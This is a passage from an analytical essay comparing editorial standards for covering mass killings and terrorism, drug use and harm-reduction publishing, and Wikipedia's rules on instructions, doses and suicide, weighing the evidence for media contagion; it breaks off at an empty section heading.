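The annex on mass killings in the WHO suicide guide recommends paying less attention to perpetrators, because others may identify with them and be inspired to do the same. The advice comes from Suicide Awareness Voices of Education, an American charity with its own recommendations for reporting mass shootings.

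American campaigns such as No Notoriety and Don't Name Them focus on the killer's name and picture. Tom and Caren Teves started No Notoriety after a gunman killed their son in a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, in 2012. No Notoriety asks news organisations to play down the killer's name and likeness, except while he is at large and publicity could help the police catch him.

Evidence about killers who modelled themselves on a particular predecessor lends support to these campaigns. *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States* (Diouane and Silver, 2026) describes research that identified such copycats from their own statements and from striking similarities to their role models. Nearly 80 percent attacked more than a year after their role model did, and the average gap was about eight years. Someone who admires a stranger's crime eight years later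 has probably found the killer's name, face and life story in old coverage. This is a plausible argument for playing down those details, but it is an inference, because the research did not compare coverage that named killers with coverage that did not.

Leaving out a killer's name altogether makes it hard for reporters to explain how he got his weapon and whether anyone had warned the police, which the public has good reason to ask. People may also spread the wrong name. Using the name once, well below the headline, avoids most of these problems. WHO gives similar advice for editors who insist on including the method of a suicide.

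Ofcom allows extremists on air and accepts that interviewing them can be in the public interest, but it is concerned that a programme might give someone an uncritical platform to advocate crime. It bars broadcasters from paying convicted or confessed criminals to talk about their crimes, unless the public interest justifies it.

### The attacker's words and the word "terrorist"

*Terrorism and the Media* (Marthoz, 2016), a UNESCO handbook for journalists, advises them to examine carefully whom they quote, what messages they pass on and how they put the information in context. If a killer calls himself a soldier and his victims invaders, for example, a reporter who uses either word without attribution has accepted part of the killer's account of what happened.

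Journalists disagree about what to call the killer instead. According to The Jerusalem Post, the BBC's Editorial Guidelines allow "terrorist" only "with attribution", meaning when quoting or citing someone else's use of the word. In June 2025 a BBC presenter called Hamas, the Palestinian armed group, "the terror group" during a news broadcast. Arab News' *BBC criticizes news presenter for calling Hamas a 'terror group'* (2025) reports that the BBC's complaints unit found a breach of editorial standards that September. The BBC had just replaced its 2019 guidelines, as Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* explains, but the older edition had much the same rule.

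The BBC avoids the word "terrorist" because it considers terrorism an emotive subject with political overtones and says the word can be a barrier to understanding, according to Press Gazette's *BBC defends decision not to use word terrorist in Hamas reporting*. The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, also avoids it because, according to its stylebook as quoted by Poynter (2025), "terrorist" and "terrorism" have become politicized and people often apply them inconsistently. John Simpson, a veteran BBC correspondent, said that calling someone a terrorist means taking sides. The BBC adds that its audience still hears the word many times, attributed to whoever used it. Encyclopedia editors have comparable rules for loaded labels.

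A presenter at another broadcaster makes the opposing case in Reaction's *The BBC has blundered*. He argues that Hamas's raids were terror attacks and that the British government has proscribed the group as a terror organisation, so a presenter who uses the word adds no judgement of his own. He says the BBC still makes a value judgement when it withholds an accurate term to avoid controversy.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A reporter can establish that gunmen deliberately killed civilians, and Ofcom refers broadcasters to a definition of terrorism in British law. But governments' lists of terrorist organisations differ, and a broadcaster with a worldwide audience can't treat one government's list as everybody's. A reporter who says "Hamas, which the British government has proscribed as a terrorist organisation" would follow the BBC's rule and still tell listeners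 the legal position.

The critics have a stronger case when neutral language replaces a plain description of the act. "Militants were involved in an incident" obscures the moral facts, which "gunmen shot unarmed families in their homes" makes clear without any label.

Attackers do not always reject the label "terrorist." AP (2026) reports on the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019. A court found that he refused his lawyers' offer to try to negotiate away the terrorism charge because he wanted to be known as a terrorist.

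### Victims and context

An attacker may also want to change how people treat each other. Frank La Rue, then an assistant director-general of UNESCO, said that terrorists aim to "cleave society down the centre" by provoking repression and discrimination. In remarks quoted by the Ethical Journalism Network, he explained that persecution would seem to confirm the terrorists' predictions and attract followers. By that reasoning, a report that blames a whole community for an attack helps the attacker, even if it condemns him throughout.

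UNESCO's handbook also covers topics beyond quotations, such as how to report on victims, handle rumours and interview terrorists. *Reporting on Violent Extremism and Terrorism*, from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), repeats UNESCO's warning against sensationalizing events to attract "eyes, ears and clicks". Some of the later guidance, like some of the WHO guide, concerns matters that never appear in the published text. For example, UNESCO's *Media and the Coverage of Terrorism* (2022), a manual for people who train journalists, covers how reporters can protect themselves. Of 156 journalists and media workers killed in 2018 and 2019, 24 died in attacks by terrorists and other violent extremists.

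WHO's annex is more specific about context. Suicidal thoughts are common and terrorist attacks are extremely rare, so a report that explains an attack by the attacker's suicidal thoughts stigmatizes many harmless people. WHO adds that most mass killers who die by suicide had no diagnosed mental health condition. It prefers "homicidal bombing" to "suicide bombing" and "mass killing" to "murder suicide" because the main purpose is to kill others and only some perpetrators are suicidal.

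In American shootings, WHO's "some" is a large share. *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, 2015) found that 46 percent of those who carried out mass killings with firearms died by suicide, including those who provoked the police into shooting them. WHO's wording makes sense as a way to avoid stigma, but a reporter who never mentioned suicide in these stories would leave out something important.

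### Rules for one trial in Christchurch

New Zealand's main news organisations had to apply several of these aims at once. In April 2019, weeks after the mosque shootings, senior editors at TVNZ, Stuff, MediaWorks, NZME and RNZ agreed on rules for covering the attacker's trial, aware that he might try to use it to promote white supremacist or terrorist views. Their two-page protocol is the NZ Media Freedom Committee's *Reporting the Trial of Brenton Tarrant* (2019).

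The editors promised to limit coverage of statements that "actively champion white supremacist or terrorist ideology", including the accused's manifesto, as far as the principles of open justice allowed. They agreed not to broadcast or report any message, image, symbol or hand signal from the accused or his associates supporting white supremacist ideology. If a picture unavoidably included such a signal, they would pixellate the signal. They would send experienced reporters where possible. Any change to the rules needed the signatures of all the parties.

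Only the first promise allows for open justice. A racist speech from the dock would have been both a statement and a message, so an editor could have used the protocol to justify reporting part of it or none of it. Hal Crawford of MediaWorks, who signed the protocol, stressed the first approach. In Newshub's *New Zealand media organisations agree to protocols* (2019), he said that the guidelines had to be consistent with open justice and that "we don't suppress information needlessly".

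The protocol didn't restrict the use of the accused's name, which is in its title. It also didn't follow the BBC on labels, and used the phrase "the terror attack" when the only charges it listed were murder and attempted murder. Its editors wanted to deny the accused publicity but evidently saw no need to describe the attack neutrally.

He pleaded guilty in March 2020, so the trial never took place. The judge set his own conditions for coverage of the sentencing that August. In *Conditions of media coverage and remote accessing*, Mander (2020) acknowledged a duty to ensure that nobody used the court as a platform. He banned live reporting and let journalists publish only during the midday break and at the end of the day, after he had decided whether any restrictions should apply. Cameras could show victims giving their statements only if the victims expressly consented. He also reminded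 the media that republishing the manifesto or the video of the attack was a crime in New Zealand.

People still worried about what the gunman would say, particularly after he dismissed his lawyers to represent himself. A Norwegian mass killer had used his 2012 trial to preach white supremacy. But the Christchurch gunman barely spoke, and RNZ's *Media spotlight survivors and victims as gunman faces justice* (2020) describes coverage that centred on the survivors and bereaved families. One widow talked about her husband's cooking and his "lame dad jokes".

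The coverage was what the editors had hoped for, but little of that was their doing. The judge controlled the timing, the law kept the manifesto out, and the gunman said and did little that reporters needed to leave out. He later tried to withdraw his guilty pleas, which could have led to a trial, but the Court of Appeal dismissed the attempt in April 2026. The protocol will therefore probably never be used at the kind of trial it was written for.

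### Evidence of contagion

Towers and colleagues looked for contagion in the dates of American attacks. Their model has two parts. A baseline rate covers everything that is not contagion, and each attack then adds a temporary extra risk that fades with time:

expected attacks on a given day = baseline + *N* × (the sum, over all earlier attacks, of the share of each one's influence that falls on that day)

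*N* is the average number of new attacks that one attack incites, and this influence fades exponentially over an average of *T* days. If *N* is zero, only the baseline remains. The *p*-value is the probability that the data would favour contagion at least this strongly if there were no contagion.

| Type of attack | Number | *N* (95% interval) | *T* in days (95% interval) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
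| Killings of four or more people, with firearms | 176 | 0.30 (0.12–0.56) | 13.2 (4.3–46.8) | 0.002 |
| Killings of four or more people, without firearms | 56 | 0.23 (0.04–0.64) | 11.9 (3.2–89.5) | 0.037 |
| School shootings | 188 | 0.22 (0.10–0.42) | 12.9 (5.4–53.3) | below 0.001 |
| Shootings of three or more people, with at most three deaths | 373 | 0.28 (0.00–0.62) | 38 (0–90) | 0.18 |

If the first estimate is right, earlier attacks incited about three in ten of the mass killings with firearms. The estimate's uncertainty interval runs from roughly one in eight to more than half.

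The model has no measure of media coverage. Towers and colleagues suggest national news as a possible cause because attacks close together in time were not also close geographically. They also suggest that the shootings with fewer deaths showed no significant contagion because such shootings are more common and less sensational. However, the estimate for those shootings, 0.28, is almost the same as for the deadlier ones but less precise, so there is little reason to think from the table that fewer deaths mean less contagion.

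Other researchers have often found no short-term effect. Diouane and Silver cite two replications that used the same data and found no contagion, though Towers attributed the difference to whether the analysts grouped the dates into bins. Another study they cite included media coverage in its model and found no short-term effect on the number of public mass shootings, and another detected no prominent contagion in public mass killings, only signs of a subtle effect.

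Diouane and Silver studied 200 public mass shootings from 1966 to 2024 to see whether a killer's fate influenced later attacks. They estimated that each attack whose perpetrator survived triggered an average of 0.34 attacks in which the perpetrator died at the scene, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.81. Survivors' cases stay in the news longer, so publicity could explain the result. But their model allows only values between 0 and 1 for this estimate, so the interval would have excluded zero whatever the data. The typical delay before a triggered attack also fell from 20 days to about four when they left out attacks before 2000, which suggests that the estimate is unstable.

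To isolate the effect of coverage, researchers need something that changes the news without otherwise changing the risk of an attack. Jetter and Walker (2018) used disasters around the world, which push shootings off the evening news. Boyd and Molyneux (2020), in *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, cite their work as linking media coverage to both the idea of a mass shooting and its execution. Jetter and Walker's design is better for testing the media's effect than a study of dates alone, provided the disasters affect potential killers only through the news.

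### Why the evidence is weaker than for suicide

Mass killings are far rarer than suicides. The estimated number of extra suicides after Robin Williams's death alone is more than nine times the number of public mass shootings that Diouane and Silver found over 58 years. With so few events, a slight change in the definition or method can change whether a study finds contagion.

Researchers also have no region with little coverage to use as a comparison, because public mass shootings in the United States receive overwhelmingly national coverage with few regional differences. Suicide researchers could compare Austrian regions where a newspaper sold more copies with regions where it sold fewer. Anything else that raised the risk of attacks for a few weeks could also look like contagion in the model, unless the baseline accounted for it. In the data that Towers and colleagues used, mass killings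 with firearms happened about every 12.5 days, which is roughly how long they estimated the influence of each one to last. Almost every attack therefore followed soon after another, whether or not the two were connected.

A model that looks for extra attacks within weeks of a news story will miss copycats who wait for years, and over eight years too much else changes for anyone to isolate the story's effect. The copycats' own statements are strong evidence that coverage influenced them, and population studies of suicide have no close equivalent. But the statements can't show how many attacks there would have been without the coverage.

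None of these studies compares the content of news reports, as the Austrian newspaper study did for suicide, so there is no estimate of how much a name, a portrait or a quotation from a manifesto adds to the risk. This uncertainty matters most for the rules on publicity, which depend on the claim that attention inspires imitators. Ofcom's rule on essential details depends only on the much simpler claim that somebody could use those details.

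## Drug reporting and harm-reduction publishing

Publishers disagree about whether to include practical detail about drugs, whereas codes for covering suicide and terrorism treat such detail mainly as a danger. Guides for journalists concentrate on stigma and sensationalism, and some advise reporters to leave practical detail out. Publishers who write for people who use drugs include a good deal of it, because someone who has a pill is safer knowing that it may be unusually strong. Their work is part of harm reduction, which aims to make drug use less dangerous for people without requiring them to stop.

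### Guidance for journalists

The Australian Press Council's *Drugs and drug addiction* (2001) is the guide most like the suicide codes. It advises newspapers not to quote a lethal dose, describe in detail how people take a drug, or print anything that could help someone make it. It also advises them not to exaggerate or minimise a drug's harm, and not to encourage readers to experiment, for example by playing up the "glamour" of the dangers. By this standard, even a story that condemns a drug throughout can encourage people to try it.

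Mindframe, an Australian programme that since 2002 has trained journalists to cover suicide, added guidelines on alcohol and other drugs (AOD) in March 2019. In *Helpful ways to communicate about AOD*, Mindframe asks reporters to treat harmful use as a public health issue and not a moral failing. It also asks them to compare any new drug with others, including alcohol and tobacco, because existing drugs remain harmful when a new one arrives. Mindframe objects to the language of war and to the word "epidemic", which WHO also objects to in coverage of suicide. Describing people who use drugs as "hopeless" may discourage them from seeking help.

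Much of the other guidance concerns how to describe people who use drugs. The Associated Press added an entry on addiction to its stylebook in 2017. According to Slate's *Journalists, Stop Using Words Like Addict and Drug Abuser* (2017), the entry advises against "addict", "alcoholic", "user" and "abuser", except in quotations and the names of organisations. A reporter can write "people with heroin addiction" or "he used drugs" instead. The exception for names is necessary because a filter that counted the word "abuse" would flag every article that cites the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), the American government's institute for research on drug use.

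NIDA's *Words Matter*, a handout for clinicians, explains why it recommends replacing certain terms. It prefers "person with a substance use disorder" because the phrase describes a condition someone has and doesn't define them by it. Some of its corrections are for accuracy as well as courtesy. It rejects "addicted baby", for instance, because addiction is a behavioural disorder, and a newborn can have withdrawal symptoms but not an addiction.

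The guides don't agree on the replacements. Multnomah County, in Oregon, follows AP in accepting "addiction" for the issue in general. AIVL, a national body of Australian harm-reduction organisations, published *Reporting on Harm Reduction & People Who Use Drugs*, a guide written by people who use drugs. It rejects "addiction" as the default term because not all drug use is harmful or out of control, and prefers "using drugs". A reporter who meets someone taking a pill at a festival, for example, knows that the person uses drugs, but not whether they have a disorder. No term is entirely neutral. DrugWise's *Drug abuse or misuse* notes that people who consider non-medical drug use wrong tend to say "abuse" or "misuse", while many who work in the field prefer "use".

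Some of AIVL's suggestions change the claim as well as the wording. For example, it suggests replacing "Drug use is responsible for a rise in crime rates" with the claim that problems such as poverty and insecure housing can contribute to crime. The replacement is kinder and may well be more accurate, but a reporter would need evidence for either claim.

### Evidence on wording and coverage

NIDA advises against "abuse" because research has associated the word with negative judgments and punishment. The best-known test is a randomised study by Kelly and Westerhoff from 2010. More than 500 mental health professionals read about a patient described as either a "substance abuser" or someone with "a substance use disorder". Those who read "substance abuser" agreed more that the patient was to blame and deserved punitive measures. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the label itself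 affects judgment. But the study measured opinions about a patient on paper, so it couldn't show whether changing a newspaper's vocabulary helps more people get treatment.

There is much less evidence for the guides as a whole. *Evidence Check* (Kay-Lambkin, Hunt and colleagues, 2018), a research review for Everymind, the organisation that runs Mindframe, found 28 studies of how drug coverage affects the public and four existing guidelines, none of them properly tested. Earlier research had found that Australian journalists did not routinely know or follow the Press Council's rules. *Media reporting on alcohol and other drugs in Australia* (2023) compared news items with the Mindframe guidelines, but the items dated from 2016 and 2017, before the guidelines existed. The study provides a baseline for later comparison but doesn't show that the guidelines reduce stigma, although Mindframe says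 that it "reaffirms" their potential to do so.

One study in the review, by Dasgupta and colleagues (2009), compared the number of American news reports that mentioned prescription opioids by generic or brand name with deaths from opioid poisoning between 1999 and 2005. The volume of reports accounted for 88 percent of the variation in deaths. Doctors were also prescribing more opioids in those years, which could have increased both the deaths and the news about them, so the correlation is weak evidence that coverage caused deaths. Other studies in the review found, by contrast, that doctors prescribed fewer opioids after the media reported on high levels of prescribing.

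Kay-Lambkin and colleagues advise reporters to leave out the names of drugs involved in deaths, because the names may arouse interest. They cite Forsyth's finding that reports of drug deaths increased interest in buying the drug involved. They rate the evidence on drug names "Excellent" in their executive summary but only "Satisfactory" in their detailed grading. There, they give the top grade to the finding that people drink or use drugs more when the media present doing so as normal or even healthy.

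Exaggeration also reduces trust. In an Australian survey of 2,296 young people described in the review, 58 percent thought that the news exaggerated the dangers of illicit drugs, and nearly 60 percent did not trust journalists to tell the truth about them. Readers who have learned to discount warnings may ignore accurate ones too. American news outlets have repeatedly reported that police officers overdosed after briefly touching fentanyl, a powerful opioid. Toxicologists consider such overdoses extremely unlikely, but the stories could make bystanders afraid to help someone who has stopped breathing.

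Alarm can affect policy too. When Australian media raised a panic about Kronic, a synthetic form of cannabis, Google searches for it rose sharply. Governments banned individual compounds, and manufacturers developed new ones that the bans didn't cover.

### How a harm-reduction text works

Harm-reduction texts are usually written for people who already use drugs or are about to, which explains most of what looks odd in them to an outsider. For example, a handout from Optum Health Education advises people who use opioids to go slowly after a period without them, and to take care when switching between pills because strengths vary. This advice is of no use to someone who has never taken an opioid, but it addresses two common ways that regular users overdose by mistake.

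*Six ways to use alcohol more safely* (2019), a leaflet from the Canadian mental health hospital CAMH, offers "information to make your own decisions". It lists the possible effects of mixing alcohol with other drugs, from cramps to loss of consciousness and death, all in the same plain tone. It also has a section on when it is safest not to drink. A text can therefore recommend abstinence and still count as harm reduction, provided it also helps readers who won't abstain.

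Drug alerts apply the same approach to urgent news. A health agency or drug service issues one when, say, a dangerously strong batch is on sale. The information may come from hospitals or from drug checking, in which a service analyses a sample to find out what it contains. DanceSafe, an American charity, offers such checks at festivals. An invented alert shows how the parts fit together, with square brackets for the particulars:

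> Pills sold as [drug] at [place] this weekend may be much stronger than usual. We have tested only one, and others may differ. The safest choice is not to take them. If you do, don't mix them with alcohol or other drugs, and don't be alone. If someone can't be woken or is struggling to breathe, call an ambulance and stay with them.

The alert states the risk first and then how little the test established, because a reader might otherwise take a reassuring result for one pill as a guarantee about the next. It advises against taking the pills without condemning anyone who does, and the rest of the alert is for readers who take them anyway. A newspaper could report the same test under the headline "Killer pills flood festival", which sounds sterner but gives readers no advice they can act on.

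People who work with drug users want such alerts. *Co-designing drug alerts for health and community workers* surveyed 184 workers in Victoria, Australia. Of these, 98 percent considered timely, reliable alerts about unexpected changes in the drug market important, but 64 percent said they didn't get enough of this information. The workers saw themselves as "conduits" who pass alerts on, so an alert has to make sense to both a nurse and the person who bought the pill.

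### How Erowid reviews user reports

Erowid, an American website about psychoactive drugs, publishes accounts that its visitors write about their own drug use. By November 2015 it had received more than 100,000 of these "experience reports" and published over 24,000, by its own count. The reports are a hard case for any editorial standard because the writers are mostly anonymous, often break the law, and sometimes enjoy the drugs.

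Erowid's *Experience Report Reviewing* (2002) describes how volunteers chose what to publish. A trained reviewer read each report and could make it public immediately, but it became a permanent part of the collection only after a second, more senior reviewer approved it. Rejection also took two people. The first hid the report, and the second deleted it. By October 2002, the reviewers had read 10,719 reports, publishing 42 percent and declining 57 percent. Thousands more were waiting, and fewer than half of the volunteers who agreed to review 40 reports finished them.

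Reviewers rejected reports that they thought were false, that they couldn't read, or that contained little more than a list of what people did while high. They also usually deleted a report if they couldn't tell which drug the author had taken, since readers could learn almost nothing from it. They did not reject reports for approving of drug use. One reviewer, Scotto, was disheartened by how often people described destructive use as if it were wonderful, but he tried not to let his disapproval decide whether a report had value.

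Reviewers rated each published report from "Marginal" to "Amazing", and fewer than one in a hundred received the top grade. They graded a report "Cellar" if it was unfit to display but contained a little useful data, such as an effect nobody had described before. Erowid originally kept these reports for internal research. It later added a button that lets readers see them in search results, and admitted in its *Milestone* that it was "not 100% certain this is a good idea".

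The rating measures a report's quality, and separate labels describe the kind of experience, so a well-written account of a disaster can earn a high grade. Vice's *How the Most Extreme Trips on Erowid Transformed Modern Drug Culture* describes a reader who used Erowid's many reports of terrible experiences with datura, a poisonous plant, to talk a friend out of trying it. This is one anecdote, but it shows why an editor might want to keep frightening stories in the collection.

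Erowid's reviewers generally left an author's language alone, mistakes included, because the style helps readers judge who is speaking. But if an author wrote that a drug "gives you" a certain feeling, the reviewers changed it to "gives me". They also rewrote advice such as "first time users should always..." as something the author had learned. These edits avoid presenting one person's experience as true of everyone, which matters because people react so differently to the same drug.

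The rule changes the pronoun but removes no operational detail, so someone can follow a first-person account as easily as a set of instructions with the same particulars. Erowid's *Details about Providing an Email Address* states that some of the activities in the reports are dangerous or illegal and that Erowid recommends none of them. It also forbids anyone to use the reports to train AI without written approval, so a developer who finds them in a web crawl has to resolve the question of permission before scoring them.

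### When detail protects

Harm-reduction publishing conflicts with suicide-reporting guidance because their readers want different things. A suicidal reader may use practical detail to attempt suicide, so WHO asks reporters to omit it. Most people who take drugs intend to survive, but they can die because they misjudge the strength, don't know what they have taken, or combine it with something else, so a lack of information is often what endangers them.

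The table compares advice to journalists with harm-reduction practice. The advice in the first row comes from Kay-Lambkin and colleagues, and the rest comes from the Australian Press Council.

| Detail | Advice to journalists | Place in harm reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Name of a drug linked to deaths | Leave it out | Readers need it to recognise the drug |
| Lethal dose | Don't quote it | A warning can do without it |
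| How people take the drug | Avoid detailed accounts | Handouts explain which ways are less risky |
| How to make the drug | Leave it out | Doesn't help anyone take it more safely |

The two traditions conflict on the first and third rows but hardly on the others. CAMH warns frankly that a mixture can stop someone's breathing, without stating an amount. An alert can warn that a pill is unusually strong without saying how many would kill. Erowid goes further and has pages on dosage, as The New Yorker's *A Field Guide to Psychedelics* notes, whereas Wikipedia has a rule restricting doses.

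Amounts are the hardest detail to judge. Telling readers what dose to stay below can reduce harm, while stating a lethal dose mainly helps someone who wants to reach it. But a desperate reader can estimate the lethal dose from the limit, and some people who use drugs are also suicidal. No wording is safe both for readers trying to avoid an overdose and for those seeking one. Publishers manage the risk partly by choosing where a text appears, such as in a leaflet handed out at a needle exchange, but they lose that control once it is on the open web.

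An alert that gives the name and appearance of a strong batch may save a life during the weekend the batch is on sale. A year later, the alert protects almost nobody and could mislead a reader who assumes that similar pills are still the same strength. Its general advice about mixing drugs and calling an ambulance remains sound.

### Whether alerts change behaviour

People who write drug alerts worry that a warning about a drug's strength can advertise it. *We don't live in a harm reduction world*, a study of the tensions in designing alerts, quotes a worker who had not used drugs for 20 years but read a warning about strong heroin and thought, "oh my god the heroin looks great". The worker hesitated to pass on some alerts for fear that the wording would send clients looking for the drug.

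*Risk communication about high-dose MDMA* tested a version of this worry. The researchers asked people who use MDMA, also known as ecstasy, to imagine having pills that might be twice as strong as normal. Some of them also saw a drug alert. Those who saw it were more likely to say they would not take the drug at all, rather than take less, their usual amount or more. Changing how the alert described the dose, the effects and the ways to reduce harm made no difference to what people intended to do.

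The result is encouraging, but the study measured intentions, and people may behave differently at a festival than in a survey. The participants also imagined pills they already had, so the study can't show whether an alert prompts other people to buy them, as the workers feared and as Forsyth's research on news reports suggests it might. Most people in this study and in earlier research treated strength as a reason for caution. Even the control group knew the pills might be strong, and most of its members said they would take less or none. In the earlier research, people who had their drugs checked gave similar answers when the result showed more MDMA than they expected.

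### Does frank information normalise drug use?

Opponents of harm reduction argue that advice on safer use makes drug use seem normal and weakens the case for abstaining. In *Primary Prevention & Demand Reduction Priority*, Shane Varcoe says that no level of drug use is safe for the developing brain, and that education increasingly undermines young people's capacity to say "no thank you". His document is advocacy and does not test the effects of harm-reduction texts, but the mechanism he fears is plausible. In a Mexican survey of 1,243 young people in the *Evidence Check*, those who had seen media reports about young people's drinking were more likely to think it normal, and this belief was associated with drinking more. A leaflet that assumes its reader takes drugs could likewise make drug use seem normal.

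The strongest evidence for normalisation, however, concerns a different kind of text from harm-reduction advice. Kay-Lambkin and colleagues rely on two systematic reviews, which found that adolescents were more likely to start drinking, smoking or using drugs after exposure to these substances in the media, with the clearest results for alcohol and tobacco. One of the reviews covers alcohol advertising, and the relevant exposure was to pro-alcohol messages. An advertisement that shows attractive people drinking has little in common with a leaflet about how alcohol and other drugs can stop someone breathing. The evidence therefore gives more support to a rule against glamorising drug use than to one against discussing it frankly.

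Messages against drug use are sometimes useful. In a randomised trial among school students, those who saw a campaign about how cannabis conflicted with their aspirations reported using less of it. Australian research found that anti-drug messages worked better on people who didn't use drugs than on those who did. Australians who used heroin reported no change after seeing news about overdoses. A warning not to start suits people who don't use drugs, but it is of little use to people who do, who need to know how to avoid an overdose and what to do if one happens.

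Schools have to address both groups at once. Positive Choices, an Australian education site, teaches students to consider the person, the surroundings and the drug when they judge a risk. In its alcohol example, the site explains that the brain develops until age 25, so it is important to avoid, delay or reduce drinking. Varcoe would have little reason to object to the advice to avoid or delay drinking, and the advice to reduce it is for students who would drink anyway.

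## Encyclopedia policies on weapons, drugs and medicine

Under Wikipedia's policies, editors should inform readers without trying to influence what they do. Harm-reduction publishers, by contrast, give advice, and codes on suicide reporting are meant to prevent imitation. Editors who follow Wikipedia's policies will still keep most dangerous instructions out of articles, but mainly because instructions don't belong in an encyclopedia, and only occasionally because someone might get hurt.

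Wikipedia's rules vary by language. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) counts dozens of policies across more than two hundred language editions. The English edition's list of policies and guidelines defines policies as standards that all editors should normally follow, and guidelines as best practices that they should apply with common sense and may occasionally set aside.

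### Why the subject stays and the instructions go

The April 2024 version of Wikipedia's policy on what Wikipedia is not includes a section headed "Wikipedia is not censored". Articles may contain material that some readers find offensive, "even exceedingly so", and offensiveness is generally not enough reason to remove it. Editors remove content that breaks another policy or the law of the United States, where Wikipedia has its servers. Otherwise, they consider whether the text or image suits the article. Wikipedia therefore keeps articles on grim subjects such as nerve agents, massacres and heroin.

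The clause deals with offence and doesn't mention danger. It applies to a complaint that a photograph of a wound is disgusting, but not to a concern that a paragraph will help a bomber.

The same policy covers instructions under another heading and rules out manuals, guidebooks and textbooks. Articles should not read like recipes, tutorials or advice columns. Editors may describe how people use or do something, but may not instruct the reader "in the imperative mood" to do it.

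An invented article on an explosive shows how the two headings work together. Square brackets again stand for particulars.

| Passage | What an editor does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "A chemist first made it in [year], and mining companies soon adopted it." | Keeps it | History |
| "It breaks down very quickly, releasing heat and gas." | Keeps it | Chemistry in outline |
| "[Country] requires a licence to buy or store it." | Keeps it, with a source | Regulation |
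| "Mix [ingredients] in [amounts], then [steps]." | Removes it | Instructions |

The last row is less certain than it appears, because an editor can reword instructions as a description. In the policy's own example of repairing advice, "Do not give aspirin" becomes a statement that the WHO advises against aspirin. An editor could likewise write of the explosive, "Manufacturers mix [ingredients] in [amounts], then [steps]." That sentence describes what other people do, but a reader can follow it just as easily. Erowid's change from "gives you" to "gives me" has the same limitation.

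An editor needs other rules to remove the rewritten sentence. The policy describes an article as a summary of accepted knowledge and not "a complete exposition of all possible details", so truth and usefulness alone don't justify including a fact. Wikipedia's style guide for medical articles, *Manual of Style/Medicine-related articles*, is stricter. According to its July 2025 text, well-written encyclopedia articles "do not provide step-by-step instructions for anything". That standard rules out the sequence of steps whether or not they are phrased as commands.

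None of these provisions mentions risk. A guide to pruning roses and a guide to making a detonator both fail the instruction-manual test because both are how-to guides. The policy even suggests that how-to guides may be welcome at Wikibooks, a sister site for textbooks.

### Doses and warnings

The medical style guide tells editors to leave out doses, titration (the gradual adjustment of a dose) and prices unless secondary sources, such as reviews of research, discuss them extensively, the article's discussion needs them, or the editor is listing equivalent doses of different drugs.

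Wikipedia's rule discourages listing drug prices as well as doses because it is meant to keep articles from becoming copies of a drug formulary, a reference book for prescribers. It can therefore permit information that a rule about harm would forbid. An editor could include a lethal dose if toxicology reviews discussed it at length, although the Australian Press Council advises newspapers to omit lethal doses. The exception for equivalent doses also allows a table that could help a nurse but could mislead someone switching between opioids without supervision.

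Articles don't normally carry warnings either. Wikipedia's no disclaimers guideline defines a disclaimer as text or a template in an article that duplicates one of five site-wide pages. Readers learn from those pages that Wikipedia doesn't guarantee its accuracy, may contain objectionable content, gives no legal opinions or medical advice, and is used at their own risk. Editors may still add temporary notices about an article's state, for example that it needs cleaning up or is changing quickly.

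The medical style guide applies the same approach to individual sentences. It discourages "People with this symptom should seek medical care" because that tells the reader what to do. An editor can still write that the symptom often precedes a heart attack, if a good source supports it, but the reader has to work out what to do.

### Where the suicide rules part from WHO's

The medical style guide has a section on suicide and self-harm that looks, at first, like a shortened version of WHO's advice to journalists.

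| Point | WHO | Wikipedia's medical style guide |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed description of the act | Leave it out | Leave it out as sensationalism |
| Suicide notes | Don't print them | Omit information about them |
| Causes | Don't give a single cause | Don't oversimplify |
| "Committed suicide" | Avoid | Not banned, but the guide lists alternatives |
| Stories of coping | Encourage them | Don't give individual success stories undue attention |
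| Support services | List a few, ideally at the start | Don't link to support groups |

WHO and the style guide agree in the top three rows, but for different reasons. WHO wants to prevent deaths, while the style guide's advice here is mostly meant to avoid emotional or speculative writing. The one clear exception is its advice against presenting suicide as a "solution", which it describes as "extremely dangerous" as well as unencyclopedic.

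The two sets of rules conflict on coping stories and support services. The style guide says that stressing or playing down facts so that readers make the "right" choice is a sign that an editor is writing for patients instead of the general public. WHO asks journalists to do something close to this. Coping stories, the best-tested part of WHO's advice, are therefore among the hardest to fit into a Wikipedia article.

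### Due weight and loaded words

Wikipedia's central policy is the neutral point of view. Editors should describe the major views on a subject in an impartial tone and give each one "due weight", meaning space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, not among editors or the public. A view found in almost no reliable sources normally gets no space in a general article, even if an editor can prove it true.

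If two clinics sold a supposed cure for cancer that every medical review rejected, an article that gave the clinics and the reviews a paragraph each would break the policy on due weight, even though it would look balanced. The editor should give most of the space to the reviews and attribute the clinics' claims to the clinics. Weight also depends on the depth of detail, where a passage is placed, what appears next to it and the choice of pictures. Entman said writers use much the same devices to make a point more salient, so due weight is partly a rule about framing.

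An article about a minority view may cover it at length if readers can tell which claims belong to the minority and what most experts think. An article on an extremist movement can therefore explain the movement's doctrine in full.

The Washington Examiner's *What happened to Wikipedia's neutrality?* (2026) criticizes the policy, arguing that Wikipedians gradually changed the meaning of neutrality, beginning in August 2005 when they started to discourage "undue weight" for discredited ideas. An article written under the policy can indeed be no fairer than its choice of sources, but that matters more for a political dispute than for the toxicity of a chemical, where reliable sources seldom split into opposing sides.

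Wikipedia's Manual of Style lists words for editors to watch for, including "terrorist", "freedom fighter", "extremist" and "cult", but does not ban them. Editors should avoid such labels unless reliable sources widely use them for the subject, and should then say in the text who uses them. This is close to the BBC's practice, but adds the condition that the label be widely used.

"Tragically" and "sadly" are on the list too, because Wikipedia should take no view on whether an event was fortunate. WHO, by contrast, wants reporters to present a celebrity's suicide as a preventable tragedy. The medical style guide also calls "drug abuse" vague and judgmental and prefers "recreational use" for non-medical use, but that term doesn't fit someone who takes heroin to hold off withdrawal.

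### How editors settle an argument

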